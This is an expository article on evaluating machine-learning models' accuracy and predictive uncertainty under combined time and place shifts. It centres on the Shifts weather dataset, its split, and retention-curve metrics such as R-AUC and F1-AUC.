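# Testing predictive uncertainty and robustness when both date and place change

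## Why a random test set can mislead when date and place change

Engineers and scientists use machine-learning models to predict quantities, such as the temperature at a weather station or the fuel a ship will burn, from sensor readings and weather forecasts. A model learns from a table of past records. Each row holds a place, a time, the inputs and the target, which is the value an instrument later measured. To test the model, its makers keep some rows out of training and compare its predictions for those rows with the measured values. They usually pick the rows at random, often one in five.

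People then run the model in other months, and often in other regions. Several benchmarks reproduce this by holding out later dates, unseen places or both. They measure how much the error grows, and some also measure whether the model's *predictive uncertainty*, its estimate of how far off a prediction may be, grows too.

A random test set gives a fair estimate of future error if all rows, past and future, are drawn independently from one unchanging source. Statisticians call such rows independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d., and an i.i.d. test set is drawn at random from the same pool as the training data. Malinin, Gal and colleagues (2021) write in *Shifts*, the paper that introduced a large weather benchmark, that the i.i.d. assumption is widespread in machine learning but seldom holds in real applications.

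Weather data violate the assumption that rows are independent and come from the same distribution. Seasons and climates differ, so the rows a model is used on may not resemble its training rows. Any such difference is a *distribution shift*, and it makes the model perform worse in use. Neighbouring hours and stations share the same weather, so their rows are not independent, which makes the model's test score better than it should be. A random split hides both problems. Test data are *matched* if they come from the same period and kinds of place as the training data, and *shifted* if the period, the kind of place, or both differ.

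### Changed inputs and changed relations

Suppose a weather forecast runs one degree too warm, and a model trained on autumn and winter rows learns to subtract that degree. In July the forecast is 32 °C, a value absent from its training data. The correct prediction is still one degree lower, 31 °C. The inputs have changed but their relation to the target has not, which is called covariate shift. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) writes this condition as P(X) changing over time while P(Y | X) stays fixed. The model can still fail. A decision tree, for example, predicts an average of the training rows it groups with the new input, and those may all come from a mild day in September.

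Now suppose the forecasting centre repairs its software and the one-degree bias disappears. When the forecast is 12 °C, the measured temperature is now 12 °C instead of 11 °C. The input looks ordinary, but the learned correction is wrong. This is concept drift, which *A Scalable Approach to Covariate and Concept Drift Management* (2024) defines as a change over time in the relation between inputs and target. The relation can also differ by place. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of American names for soft drinks, which vary by region.

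In practice, unfamiliar inputs and a changed relation between inputs and outcome are hard to tell apart, because a model rarely has every input that matters. In a valley where cold air collects at night, the same forecast goes with a lower temperature than on the plain. If no column records the terrain, the valley can look like the plain in the inputs even though the relation is different. Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026) make this point about maps in *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling*. When important predictors are missing, a new region may have familiar inputs but a different relation between inputs and outcome. Unfamiliar inputs can be detected before the true value is known, but a changed relation may leave no trace in the inputs, in which case an uncertainty method that uses only the inputs cannot detect it.

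### Near-copies across a random split

Take one station and eight consecutive hours:

| Hour | 06 | 07 | 08 | 09 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature (°C) | 8.0 | 8.6 | 9.5 | 10.6 | 11.8 | 12.9 | 13.7 | 14.2 |

If a random split puts the 09:00 and 12:00 readings in the test set, a rule that uses no meteorology and simply averages the readings on either side predicts 10.65 and 13.55 °C, with a mean error of 0.1 °C. If the test set is the last two hours instead, the same rule has no later reading to average, so it repeats the 11:00 reading of 12.9 °C and its mean error rises to 1.05 °C. The rule scores better on the random split only because it can use readings from both sides of each test hour, and their average is very close to the correct answer.

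When one row in five goes to the test set at random, about 96% of test hours have at least one of their two neighbouring hours in training (1 − 0.2²). Comparing training and test scores, the usual check for overfitting, does not catch this leakage. *Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models* (2026), a study of ship data recorded once a second, found that the two scores were close for all six models under random splits. When the test set was the last fifth of the record, the scores diverged sharply for the models built from many decision trees.

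Nearby stations can make a random test set misleading, just as adjacent hours can. Alve, Mahmud and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *RainCheck*, using 618,650 daily records from 35 rain stations in Bangladesh. Their models predicted whether at least 1 mm of rain would fall the next day. They scored the predictions by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random wet day above a random dry one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). One model, a random forest, received only the station, year, month and day, with no information about the weather. They compared it with climatology, the long-run frequency of rain for that time of year.

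| AUC for next-day rain (Alve and colleagues) | Random split | Later years, same stations | Later years, unseen stations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, station and date only | 0.889 | 0.835 | 0.832 |
| Random forest with recent rainfall added | 0.883 | 0.879 | 0.877 |
| Climatology | 0.847 | 0.859 | 0.854 |

The random forest without weather inputs scores best under the random split but falls below climatology on later years. The later years were not harder to predict, since climatology scores slightly better on them. The random forest did worse because it no longer had other stations' records from the day it was predicting. A random split leaves about 80% of those records in the training set, and when it rains at one station it often rains at others. Alve and colleagues confirmed this by giving another model the average rainfall at all other stations on the day to be predicted, which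 no real forecaster could have. That model's AUC on later years rose from 0.849 to 0.921.

In the middle row of the table, the model can use recent rain at its own station, so it gains less from looking up the day, and its AUC hardly changes between splits. The inflation therefore depends on the inputs as well as the split, and readers can't correct a published random-split score by subtracting a standard amount. The inflation also depends on the target. For the *amount* of rain, the same model explains 22% of the variance both under the random split and in later years, but only 17% at unseen stations.

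Essus, Vatsavai and Rachunok (2026), in *Data Leakage Inflates Generalizability of Power Outage Prediction Models*, found a similar dependence in a study that predicts power cuts in US East Coast counties from weather data. With basic weather inputs, the mean error in customers without power was 1,807 under a random split, 2,186 for states left out of the training and 2,766 for outage events left out. Expressed as a share of each county's customers, the errors were 0.060, 0.061 and 0.078. Most of the penalty for a new state therefore vanishes once the model no longer has to guess how many people live there, though the average conceals states where it did worse than a constant guess. (That constant was the average of the test rows themselves, which nobody knows in advance, so it is a demanding baseline.)

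A random split is sometimes a suitable test. Linnenbrink and colleagues review cases where the choice of test completely changes the conclusion. In one global map of soil nematodes, the share of variance explained fell from 0.46 under random splits to 0.19 under spatial ones. But they also report that random splits work well when the training points are scattered at random over the area to be mapped, and that holding out whole blocks of land can then underestimate the model's accuracy. In that setting the model has to fill the gaps between training points, and a random test set measures how well it does so. Near-copies of training data in the test set do not always inflate a score either. *Fields of The World* (2024), a benchmark for outlining farm fields in satellite images, compared test patches that touch training patches with test patches that do not, and found no significant difference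 in any country. This eases the concern about adjacent patches but does not show how well a model would do in a country with no training images.

Researchers have several ways to keep near-copies from being split between the training and test sets. For forecasts at a single site, *Forecasting threshold exceedance of atmospheric variables at a specific location* (2026) assigned each calendar date entirely to one set. *Neural Conjugate Aggregation* (Aytin, Demir and colleagues, 2026) cut one air-quality record into seven-day blocks with 36-hour gaps between them. Both methods make the score more reliable, but their test days still match the training data in season and site, so they don't show how a model would perform in a new season or climate. *Explainable AI for Solar PV Power Forecasting* (2026) recommends reserving the final period of the record, ideally a full year, which tests the model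 on later dates but still at sites in the training data.

### How a model can state its uncertainty

Testing a model on held-out later dates and new places shows that it fails there. A user deciding whether to trust tomorrow's prediction also needs a warning attached to that prediction.

The simplest arrangement is a model with two outputs, a mean μ and a variance σ². The mean is the prediction, and the variance describes how widely the true value may scatter around it. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, train such a model by minimising, for each row with true value y,

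$$\frac{\log \sigma^2}{2} + \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

A large error adds less to the loss when the predicted variance σ² is large, because σ² divides the squared error. The logarithm term increases with σ², so predicting a large variance for every input does not minimise the loss. Over many training rows, the two terms together push σ² towards the typical squared error for each kind of input. If a kind of input never occurred in training, σ² has not been fitted to any real errors for it.

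An *ensemble*, several models trained separately on the same task, helps with this gap. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues give every neural network the full training set and vary only its random starting point and the order of the rows; they suggest five networks as a default. Where data are plentiful, the data force the networks to agree. Elsewhere they are free to differ, and the size of their disagreement is a sign that relevant data were lacking. For M models the combined mean μ\* is the average of the individual means, and the combined variance is

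$$\sigma_*^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \sigma_m^2 \;+\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_m (\mu_m-\mu_*)^2 .$$

The left-hand sum is the mean of the predicted variances, which estimates noise that more data would not remove, such as the effect of a passing cloud that no input records. The right-hand sum is the variance of the predicted means, which estimates *knowledge uncertainty* (also called epistemic uncertainty in many papers), which comes from a lack of relevant training data. The two sums add up to the *total uncertainty*.

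Here are three models predicting a temperature, once for a familiar input and once for an unfamiliar one:

| | Predicted means (°C) | Predicted variances | Mean of variances | Variance of means | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | 14, 15, 16 | 2, 3, 4 | 3 | 0.67 | 3.67 |
| Unfamiliar input | 11, 15, 19 | 2, 3, 4 | 3 | 10.67 | 13.67 |

The ensemble predicts 15 °C for both inputs. If its errors are normally distributed, its 95% interval runs from about 11.2 to 18.8 °C for the familiar input and from about 7.8 to 22.2 °C for the unfamiliar one. The interval is wider only because the ensemble's members disagree more, since their individual variances are the same in both rows.

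However, agreement among the models is weak evidence that they are right. If all three have learned to subtract a degree from the forecast, and that correction is no longer appropriate, they will make the same error and the variance of their means will stay small. Ensembles should handle a change in the inputs better than a change in the relation between inputs and outcome, and a real change of season or climate may well involve both.

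*Calibration* is agreement between the stated uncertainty and the observed errors. *Coverage* is the share of true values that fall inside a model's prediction intervals, so 90% intervals should contain about 90% of them. On the air-quality record that Aytin and colleagues divided into weekly blocks, their model's unadjusted 90% intervals contained 80.8% of the reference values. Adjusting the intervals with reference readings raised coverage to 90.3% but made them almost four times as wide on average. Coverage therefore means little without the interval width. Average coverage can also mislead, because 98% on matched data and 82% on an equal amount of shifted data average to exactly 90%.

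### From artificial corruption to real shifts

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran a large-scale test of whether a model's stated uncertainty rises where the model fails on shifted data. They tested classifiers, which sort inputs into classes and attach a probability to each. Most of their evidence comes from two collections of photographs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They distorted the test images in 16 ways, such as blur, at five intensities each, producing 80 shifted versions of each test set. They measured calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

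Good calibration on the i.i.d. test set did not usually mean good calibration on shifted data. The clearest case is temperature scaling, which rescales a trained model's probabilities to fit held-out data that matches the training data. Over the distorted CIFAR-10 sets, the lower quartile of its calibration error was 0.022, better than the 0.031 of an ensemble of ten networks. At the upper quartile, its error was 0.180, worse than the ensemble's 0.110 but better than the 0.288 of a single uncorrected network. Ensembles did best on most measures, and five networks gave most of the benefit. But on a set of advertising records with scrambled categories, the ensemble's median calibration error (0.100) was no better than the single network's (0.097), and temperature scaling had a higher error than either (0.113).

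These results are at most suggestive for weather and sensor data. Blurring a photograph of a cat doesn't change its correct label, so the image tests change the inputs but not the relation between inputs and labels. Each distorted image can also be compared with its original, so any extra error must come from the distortion. A summer in a snowy climate has no such counterpart in the training months, so any extra error may arise because its weather is harder to predict.

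Since 2019 researchers have moved towards testing on shifts that occur naturally. Malinin and colleagues call WILDS, a collection of datasets with real shifts, a significant step, though it consists mostly of images. Their own benchmark, Shifts, added numerical prediction from tables, and *Evaluating Predictive Uncertainty and Robustness to Distributional Shift Using Real World Data* (2021) used its weather data to test three more uncertainty measures. Tests that change date and place together and also examine uncertainty are still less common than tests of accuracy alone. Alve and colleagues, for instance, check the calibration of their rain probabilities in later years at known stations, but report only AUC and explained variance for unseen stations. The Shifts weather dataset allows uncertainty to be tested when both change, because its shifted test rows come from other climates and another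 season. Its evaluation uses retention curves, which show how much error remains as the most uncertain predictions are removed.

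## The Shifts weather dataset: what it contains and how it is divided

Malinin and colleagues took the Shifts weather data from the working logs of Yandex Weather, the forecasting service of the Russian internet company Yandex. The dataset covers one year, from 1 September 2018 to 1 September 2019, and has 10 million rows from about 8,000 weather stations around the world. Yandex Research's *Weather Prediction*, the web page for a competition on the data, gives two reasons for using weather as a test. Ground stations cover some regions only thinly, and weather patterns keep changing, so predictions tend to get worse as time goes on. (The page also mentions 111 features and training data up to 1 July 2019. The paper has 123 features and a training period that ends on 8 April, and later users of the data follow the paper.)

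### Correcting three forecasts

The learned model receives predictions for a given place and hour from three physical forecast models, which simulate the atmosphere on a grid. It uses them to predict the air temperature that the weather station there measured two metres above the ground. The grid squares of the two global models are roughly 27 km across, so the temperature at a station in a valley or on a hill can differ systematically from the forecast for its square, and the learned model can learn to correct for that.

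| Source of the inputs | Columns | Runs per day | Grid spacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMC, the Canadian Meteorological Center's global model | 56 | 2 | 0.24° |
| GFS, the US Global Forecast System | 50 | 4 | 0.25° |
| WRF, a regional model that Yandex ran itself for over 60 areas | 13 | 4 | 6 km |
| Other | 4 | – | – |

Twelve of the 123 columns, four from each forecast model, concern the quantity to be predicted, the temperature at two metres. Forecast models give values for fixed hours ahead, called horizons. Each model's four columns hold the value at one horizon, the value at the next, the difference between them and an interpolated value. Most other columns describe wind, humidity, pressure, cloud, rain, snow depth and the temperature at heights up to about 20 km. The four columns in the last row of the table are the height of the ground, the height of the sun, and the normal temperature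 and pressure for the place. *More layers! End-to-end regression and uncertainty on tabular data with deep learning* (Bondarenko, 2021) includes an example row of the data, in which a station 297 m above sea level measured 31 °C where the normal was 27.0 °C.

None of the columns contains a recent reading from the station itself, so if yesterday's forecast for a station was two degrees too warm, a model can't use that error to correct today's. It has to base any correction on the forecasts and the four descriptive columns.

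The dataset has a second target for the same inputs, a precipitation class with nine values. One class is a clear, dry sky, and the other eight combine two levels of cloud (partly cloudy, cloudy) with four kinds of weather (dry, rain, sleet, snow). Some combinations are so rare that Malinin and colleagues added two artificial rows to the training data so that every class would occur at least once. Because these rows are filled with average feature values, a model can learn little about a class from them.

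The station readings come from an archive of the US weather agency NOAA. Stations report about every three hours. Yandex's engineers dropped missing values and outliers. They identified outliers by comparing each reading with earlier ones at the same station and with readings nearby. This removes readings from broken sensors, but it may also remove some genuine local extremes, where a warning of high uncertainty would be most useful. Nobody can check how many genuine extremes were removed, because Yandex deleted the raw data to save disk space.

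### Climate types

Malinin and colleagues use the Köppen classification, which sorts the world's climates by their usual temperature and rainfall, to decide which places count as shifted. Its five main types are tropical, dry, mild temperate, snow and polar. "Snow" here means a climate with cold winters, such as Moscow's, not that snow is falling. Summers in such a climate can be hot.

Each row gets its climate type from a published map that gives one type per half degree of latitude and longitude, or about 55 km from north to south. The map has a version for each year from 1901 to 2010, and the dataset uses the 2010 version. Each row takes the type of the grid point with the smallest summed difference in latitude and longitude. A mountain station can therefore get the type of the plain around it, and two nearby stations can get different types.

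A station's climate type depends only on its coordinates, so it stays the same all year. Holding out snow and polar climates therefore holds out every station in them, and none of the shifted test rows can come from a station in the training data. Some held-out stations may still be close to a training station across a climate border.

### The canonical split

| Part | Dates | Climate types | Rows |
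|---|---|---|---|
| Training | September 2018 to 8 April 2019 | tropical, dry, mild temperate | 3,129,592 |
| Matched development | as training | as training | 50,000 |
| Shifted development | 8 July to 1 September 2019 | snow | 50,000 |
| Matched evaluation | as training | as training | 561,105 |
| Shifted evaluation | 14 May to 8 July 2019 | snow, polar | 576,626 |

This is the dataset's canonical split, which its authors fixed to make results comparable. Researchers use the development rows for preliminary checks and the evaluation rows for the final score. During the competition the organisers kept the evaluation targets secret. Entrants could see the development targets but, according to Bondarenko, were not supposed to train on them.

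The split uses well under half of the data. Kolesnikov (2023) counts 4,367,323 rows in the split, which the *Wild-Tab* benchmark reuses. The unused rows include those from snow and polar stations in autumn and winter, those from the warmer climates in summer, and all those from the five weeks between 8 April and 14 May.

The evaluation rows are meant to be the harder test, even though they come from earlier dates than the development rows, because Malinin and colleagues measure distance by time of year. The development window ends on 1 September, where the training calendar begins, so its last days fall in the same season as the first days of training. Development dates are on average about 28 days from the nearest date in the training calendar, and never more than 55. Evaluation dates are about 58 days away on average, and the furthest, around 20 June, is 73 days from both ends of the training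 calendar.

Polar climates also make the evaluation set slightly more distant in place, supplying 50,659 of its 576,626 rows (9%). The shifted evaluation mainly tests models on snow climates in late spring and early summer. Despite the names of the climate types, temperatures in the evaluation set are higher on average than in the training data, because most training rows come from the northern winter.

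The shifted half of the development set comes from snow climates in summer, as does most of the shifted evaluation set, and the two probably share many stations. Anyone who chooses a model by comparing several on the shifted development rows has therefore used some information about the shift before the evaluation.

### What the models are not told

The file includes time, latitude, longitude and climate type as metadata, but not among the 123 inputs. Malinin and colleagues state that the labels describing the shift are for analysing results and should not be used to build models. They assume that developers don't know in advance whether or how the data will shift, because real conditions vary too much for anyone to collect examples of them all. They conclude that a model will sometimes fail and that its uncertainty must indicate when. They consider this setting strictly harder than that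 of WILDS, an earlier collection of naturally shifted datasets that supplies information about the shift.

This assumption is artificial for a weather service, which always knows the date and where its stations are. It makes more sense for the financial and medical tables that Malinin and colleagues want the dataset to stand in for. They argue that such tables have similar problems, with unevenly represented groups and gradual drift, but that large public datasets of this kind are hard to obtain. A hospital may well not know how its new patients differ from those in the training data.

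The inputs still contain some information about the metadata. The height of the sun depends on the date, hour and latitude, and the normal temperature indicates a good deal about the climate. A model can therefore recognise some shifted rows as unfamiliar without having the month or climate type as inputs, and the benchmark depends on this.

Group labels made almost no difference to accuracy, at least with the methods Kolesnikov tested. Kolesnikov compared ordinary training of a neural network with nine alternatives, most of which use group labels during training to find patterns that hold in every group. On the shifted evaluation rows, the mean absolute error was 1.741 °C with ordinary training and between 1.734 and 1.770 °C with the alternatives. Kolesnikov chose the settings of every model, including the one with ordinary training, by its error on the shifted development rows, which the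 original rules discourage.

### How much accuracy falls

The reference model is an ensemble of ten CatBoost models that differ only in their random seed. CatBoost is a program for gradient boosting, which adds decision trees one at a time, fitting each to reduce the errors left by the trees before it. For temperature, each model has 20,000 trees and outputs a mean and a variance. Malinin and colleagues tuned the settings only on matched development rows, without using any shifted data.

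In the table, RMSE is the root mean squared error, which gives large errors extra weight. The last column shows the accuracy of always guessing the most common precipitation class.

| Data | RMSE (°C) | Mean absolute error (°C) | Precipitation accuracy | Always guessing the commonest class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched development | 1.51 | 1.11 | 68.5% | 37.9% |
| Shifted development | 2.12 | 1.61 | 50.3% | 35.7% |
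| Matched evaluation | 1.52 | 1.11 | 68.2% | 37.9% |
| Shifted evaluation | 2.37 | 1.75 | 46.7% | 30.0% |

On the evaluation data, the ten-model ensemble's temperature RMSE is 56% higher for shifted rows (2.37 °C) than for matched ones (1.52 °C). A single model's RMSE is 2.60 °C on shifted rows and 1.60 °C on matched rows, so the ensemble helps more under shift but removes only a small part of the gap. Imprecise thermometer readings add little to these errors. Bondarenko notes that the recorded temperatures are accurate only to within one degree. If that means they are rounded to the nearest whole degree, removing the rounding error would lower the ensemble's RMSE to about 1.49 °C on matched rows and about 2.35 °C on shifted rows.

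Precipitation accuracy falls by 21.5 percentage points between the matched and shifted rows, partly because the mix of classes changes. The most common class makes up 37.9% of the matched rows but only 30.0% of the shifted rows, so always guessing that class is less accurate on the shifted rows. The ensemble beats this constant guess by 30.3 points on matched rows and 16.7 points on shifted rows, so by this measure it loses a little under half of its advantage.

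The table has no such reference for temperature. The error of the three forecasts before any correction would be the obvious one, because it would show whether the physical models also did worse on the shifted rows.

### Matched rows very probably share stations with training

The matched rows are the baseline for the whole comparison, so it matters how Malinin and colleagues chose them. They state that these rows have the same dates and climate types as the training data, but not whether they come from the same stations. They almost certainly do, judging by the row counts. The matched evaluation set is 15% of all matched rows, exact to the nearest row, which would be very unlikely if someone had set aside whole stations with differing numbers of readings. The climate mix is also similar, with mild temperate rows making up 64.6% of the training data and 64.7% of the matched evaluation data.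 Both facts are consistent with a random draw of individual rows.

In that case the matched test has the same weakness as any random split. Even if all 8,000 stations lay in the three training climates, each would average more than two matched rows a day, so most test rows have a near neighbour in training from the same station and often the same day. The station's name isn't an input to the model, but ground height together with normal temperature and pressure could nearly identify the station.

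It is hard to say how much this lowers the matched error, but the effect is probably small. The rainfall model of Alve and colleagues gained little from a random split once it had recent rainfall as an input, and the Shifts inputs are even more informative because they include three forecasts of the target. Whatever its size, the effect makes the matched error too low, so the shift appears to increase error more than it does. The error at unseen stations in the same climates and months would be a fairer baseline.

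### Season, climate and elapsed time change together

Every shifted row differs from the training data in both climate and time of year, which Kolesnikov calls a hybrid shift. This resembles a service expanding into a new region, and it is a reasonable test of whether a model's uncertainty rises when several things change at once. But the canonical split has no rows where only climate or only time of year changes, so it cannot show which one causes the extra 0.85 °C of error.

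The unused rows make other divisions possible. Malinin and colleagues used some of them to separate the effect of climate from that of time. *Wild-Time* (2022), a benchmark for shifts over time, divides the same data by date alone. It uses 4,868,155 rows from October to April for training and 540,903 from the same months for the matched test. The shifted test has 3,638,229 rows from May to August.

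The dataset contains each season only once, so no division of the data can separate seasonal effects from longer-term change. For instance, if a forecasting centre had upgraded its software in May 2019, the extra error caused by the upgrade would look seasonal.

The RMSE is 2.12 °C on the development rows and 2.37 °C on the evaluation rows, although the development rows come 13 to 21 weeks after the end of training and the evaluation rows only 5 to 13 weeks after it. If errors grew simply with elapsed time, the development rows should have the higher RMSE. The polar rows probably don't explain the difference on their own. If the snow rows in the evaluation set had an RMSE of 2.12 °C, the polar rows would need one of about 4.2 °C to bring the total up to 2.37 °C. Distance in season from the training data fits the pattern better than elapsed time does, although June may also have been harder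 to forecast than August. A second year of data from the same stations would allow a cleaner test, because a model could be trained on one winter and tested on the next, which would change the date but not the season.

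## Scoring error and uncertainty together

The ensemble's RMSE of 2.37 °C on the shifted rows is an average, so it doesn't show whether the ensemble's predicted variance is large on the rows where its errors are large.

Malinin and colleagues pool matched and shifted rows and score accuracy and uncertainty together, using two curves. Researchers have usually measured how far accuracy falls between matched and shifted rows, and then separately checked whether the model is more uncertain about the shifted ones. Malinin and colleagues object that the shifted rows and the badly predicted rows are different sets. A model may predict a July afternoon in Moscow well although its training data contain neither July nor Moscow's climate. It may also fail in the Sahara, where the climate is in the training data but stations are few.

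### The error-retention curve

Suppose a forecaster passes predictions one at a time, from most to least uncertain, to an expert who always knows the true temperature. The error-retention curve plots the mean error over all rows against the share of predictions the forecaster has kept. Rows the expert answers count in the average with zero error, so the curve rises from zero, where the expert answers everything, to the model's full error, where the expert answers nothing. R-AUC is the area under this curve, and lower is better. For temperature, Malinin and colleagues use the squared error because the mean squared error (MSE), unlike its square root, is a plain average over rows.

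If four predictions miss by 0.5, 1, 2 and 3 °C, their squared errors are 0.25, 1, 4 and 9. When the uncertainty ranks them perfectly, keeping half of them leaves the two most accurate. The two discarded predictions count as zero error, so the mean squared error is (0.25 + 1 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.31. The table gives the results for other fractions kept, under four rankings.

| Share kept | Perfect ranking | Random ranking (average) | Backwards | Largest error ranked most certain, the rest in order |
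|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/4 | 0.06 | 0.89 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 1/2 | 0.31 | 1.78 | 3.25 | 2.31 |
| 3/4 | 1.31 | 2.67 | 3.50 | 2.56 |
| 1 | 3.56 | 3.56 | 3.56 | 3.56 |
| **R-AUC** | **0.87** | **1.78** | **2.70** | **2.23** |

The areas come from joining neighbouring points with straight lines and adding up the trapezoids underneath. The same sum can be written row by row. If e₁ is the squared error of the most certain prediction and e_N that of the least certain, then

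$$\text{R-AUC}=\sum_{r=1}^{N}\frac{N-r+\tfrac12}{N^2}\,e_r .$$

*How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) derives these weights for a similar area for classifiers and notes that they add up to one half. A random ranking gives every row the same weight on average, so its expected R-AUC is half the MSE, here 1.78. This is a handy yardstick, because anyone can work it out from a published RMSE. (Adding up rectangles at the right-hand points instead of trapezoids would add MSE/2N, which is 0.45 for these four rows and negligible for a million.)

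In the last column of the table, three predictions are in perfect order, but one large, confident error makes the score worse than random. R-AUC is sensitive to such cases because it uses squared errors.

A model can score half the MSE even when its uncertainty estimates are entirely correct. This happens when the noise has the same spread on every row and the model predicts exactly that spread, because equal uncertainties give no basis for ranking the rows. A perfect ranking would depend on the actual noise in each row, which no model can predict. If the errors were normal with one fixed variance, ranking them by their actual size would lower the score to about 18% of the MSE, while a model that reported the correct spread could do no better than 50%.

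### The F1-retention curve

Malinin and colleagues see two weaknesses in R-AUC. When most errors are of similar size, the area depends more on accuracy than on the ranking by uncertainty. At low retention, once the systematic errors have been removed, the curve mostly reflects noise in the measured temperatures.

Their second curve therefore ignores the size of errors and asks only whether a prediction is acceptable. For temperature, that means a squared error below 1, on the grounds that most people can't feel a difference of one degree. (The formula in their appendix also admits an error of exactly 1, and the example here follows it.) Keeping a prediction amounts to declaring it acceptable. Precision is the share of kept predictions that really are acceptable, and recall is the share of all acceptable predictions that the forecaster has kept. F1 combines them. If the forecaster keeps k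 predictions, of which a are acceptable, and there are A acceptable ones in all,

$$F1=\frac{2a}{k+A}.$$

In the four-row example, two predictions are acceptable. With a perfect ranking, F1 is 0.67 if the forecaster keeps one prediction, 1 with two, 0.8 with three and 0.67 with all four. F1 peaks at two because the forecaster then keeps exactly the acceptable predictions. The area under the curve, F1-AUC, is 0.70 for the perfect ranking and 0.18 for the backwards one.

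A perfect ranking thus does not score 1. On a large dataset where a share p of the predictions is acceptable, integrating the formula gives

$$\text{perfect}=2p\left(1-2\ln 2+\ln\frac{1+p}{p}\right),\qquad \text{random}=2p\left(1-p\,\ln\frac{1+p}{p}\right).$$

The perfect value never exceeds about 0.715, whatever p is. For temperature, the CatBoost and neural-network models tested on the Shifts weather data score between 38% and 55% with ordinary uncertainty measures. These scores look less poor when compared with a maximum of about 71.5% instead of 100%.

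Malinin and colleagues also report F1 at 95% retention, since a real service might be able to give up one prediction in twenty but not half of them. This is a weak measure of uncertainty quality because, if 47% of predictions are acceptable, a random ranking scores 62.9 and a perfect one 66.2. Kumud Lakara and three co-authors, in *Evaluating Predictive Uncertainty and Robustness to Distributional Shift Using Real World Data*, scored the CatBoost ensemble on the development rows with four ordinary uncertainty measures and got values between 65.5 and 65.8.

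### How well the reference models rank their errors

The next table applies the half-MSE yardstick to the pooled evaluation rows. RMSE and R-AUC come from Malinin and colleagues, and the other two columns are calculated from their rounded figures. The FT-Transformer is a neural network for tabular data that they trained as an alternative to CatBoost.

| Model | RMSE (°C) | R-AUC if ranked at random | Actual R-AUC | Improvement on random |
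|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost, single model | 2.16 | 2.33 | 2.320 | under 1% |
| CatBoost, ensemble of ten | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.335 | 33% |
| FT-Transformer, single model | 2.05 | 2.10 | 1.386 | 34% |
| FT-Transformer, ensemble | 1.92 | 1.84 | 1.168 | 37% |

A single CatBoost model's variance barely ranks its squared errors. The ranking differs from random by about 0.01, well below the spread of 0.063 between models trained with different seeds. Other models' uncertainty estimates rank their errors quite well on the same rows, so the rows can't be the reason.

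In practice, an uninformative ranking does give an R-AUC close to half the MSE. Lakara and colleagues also ranked a single model's development rows by the variance of the predicted means, which is zero for every row because a single model predicts only one mean per row. They got an R-AUC of 1.953, and half the MSE on those rows is about 1.96.

The single model's score may come from a few large errors that it made confidently, as in the last column of the four-row table. An error of 20 °C counts as much as 400 errors of 1 °C. *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models* (2026), which covers a closely related area, also penalises misranked large errors more heavily than a plain rank correlation does.

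F1-AUC counts an error of 20 °C no more than an error of 2 °C, so the single model should score clearly better than random despite a few huge errors if its variance ranks the other errors well. It scores 43.41%. Its F1 at 95% retention implies that between 43% and 46% of its predictions are acceptable, so a random ranking would score between 41% and 43%. The ensemble scores 52.36%, where a random ranking would score between 43% and 45%. The single model's variance therefore ranks ordinary errors poorly, though large confident errors may well make things worse.

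A more likely cause is that each model's variance is very noisy. Lakara and colleagues scored the ensemble's predictions on the development rows using each component of its uncertainty separately. A random ranking would give a score of about 1.69.

| Uncertainty measure (CatBoost ensemble, development rows) | R-AUC | Improvement on random |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the ten variances | 1.419 | 16% |
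| Variance of the ten means | 1.287 | 24% |
| Total variance | 1.271 | 25% |
| Pairwise disagreement (EPKL) | 1.227 | 28% |

On these rows, one model's variance improves on random by only about 3%. Averaging the variances of ten models raises the improvement to 16%, without using any disagreement between the models. This is what one would expect if each variance were a weak signal with a lot of noise that differs from seed to seed. The variance of the ten models' means improves on random by even more.

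Overfitting would produce this noise. Each model has 20,000 trees, and by the end of training its errors are probably much smaller on the training rows than on new ones. A variance fitted to those training errors would be too small and would vary partly with chance patterns in the training data. The published results don't prove this, but the calibration figures below are consistent with it.

### Finding errors or recognising shifted rows

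The measure that does best in the last table, EPKL, stands for expected pairwise Kullback–Leibler divergence. The divergence measures how far one predicted distribution is from another. For two models with normal predictions it is

$$\mathrm{KL}_{ij}=\tfrac12\left[\ln\frac{\sigma_j^2}{\sigma_i^2}+\frac{\sigma_i^2+(\mu_i-\mu_j)^2}{\sigma_j^2}-1\right],$$

and EPKL is its average over all pairs. It is a measure of knowledge uncertainty, like the variance of the means, but it judges disagreement relative to the models' stated variances. Two models that each claim to be accurate to half a degree and differ by one degree disagree seriously. If each claims only to be accurate to three degrees, the same difference hardly matters.

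Total variance responds less to unfamiliar inputs than the variance of the means or EPKL does, because it also includes the ordinary noise. In the earlier example of three models and an unfamiliar input, total variance rose less than fourfold, from 3.67 to 13.67. The variance of the means rose sixteenfold, and EPKL rose about fourteenfold, from 0.43 to 5.95.

Malinin and colleagues compared how well the uncertainty measures detect unacceptable errors, scored by F1-AUC, and shifted rows, scored by ROC-AUC. ROC-AUC is the chance that a random shifted row has a higher uncertainty than a random matched one, so guessing would score 50%.

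| Evaluation rows, temperature | F1-AUC (%) | ROC-AUC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CatBoost ensemble, total variance | 52.36 | 65.99 |
| CatBoost ensemble, variance of means | 49.81 | 78.32 |
| CatBoost ensemble, EPKL | 50.40 | 79.90 |
| FT-Transformer ensemble, total variance | 53.77 | 65.03 |
| FT-Transformer ensemble, variance of means | 51.83 | 68.78 |
| FT-Transformer ensemble, EPKL | 53.58 | 67.67 |

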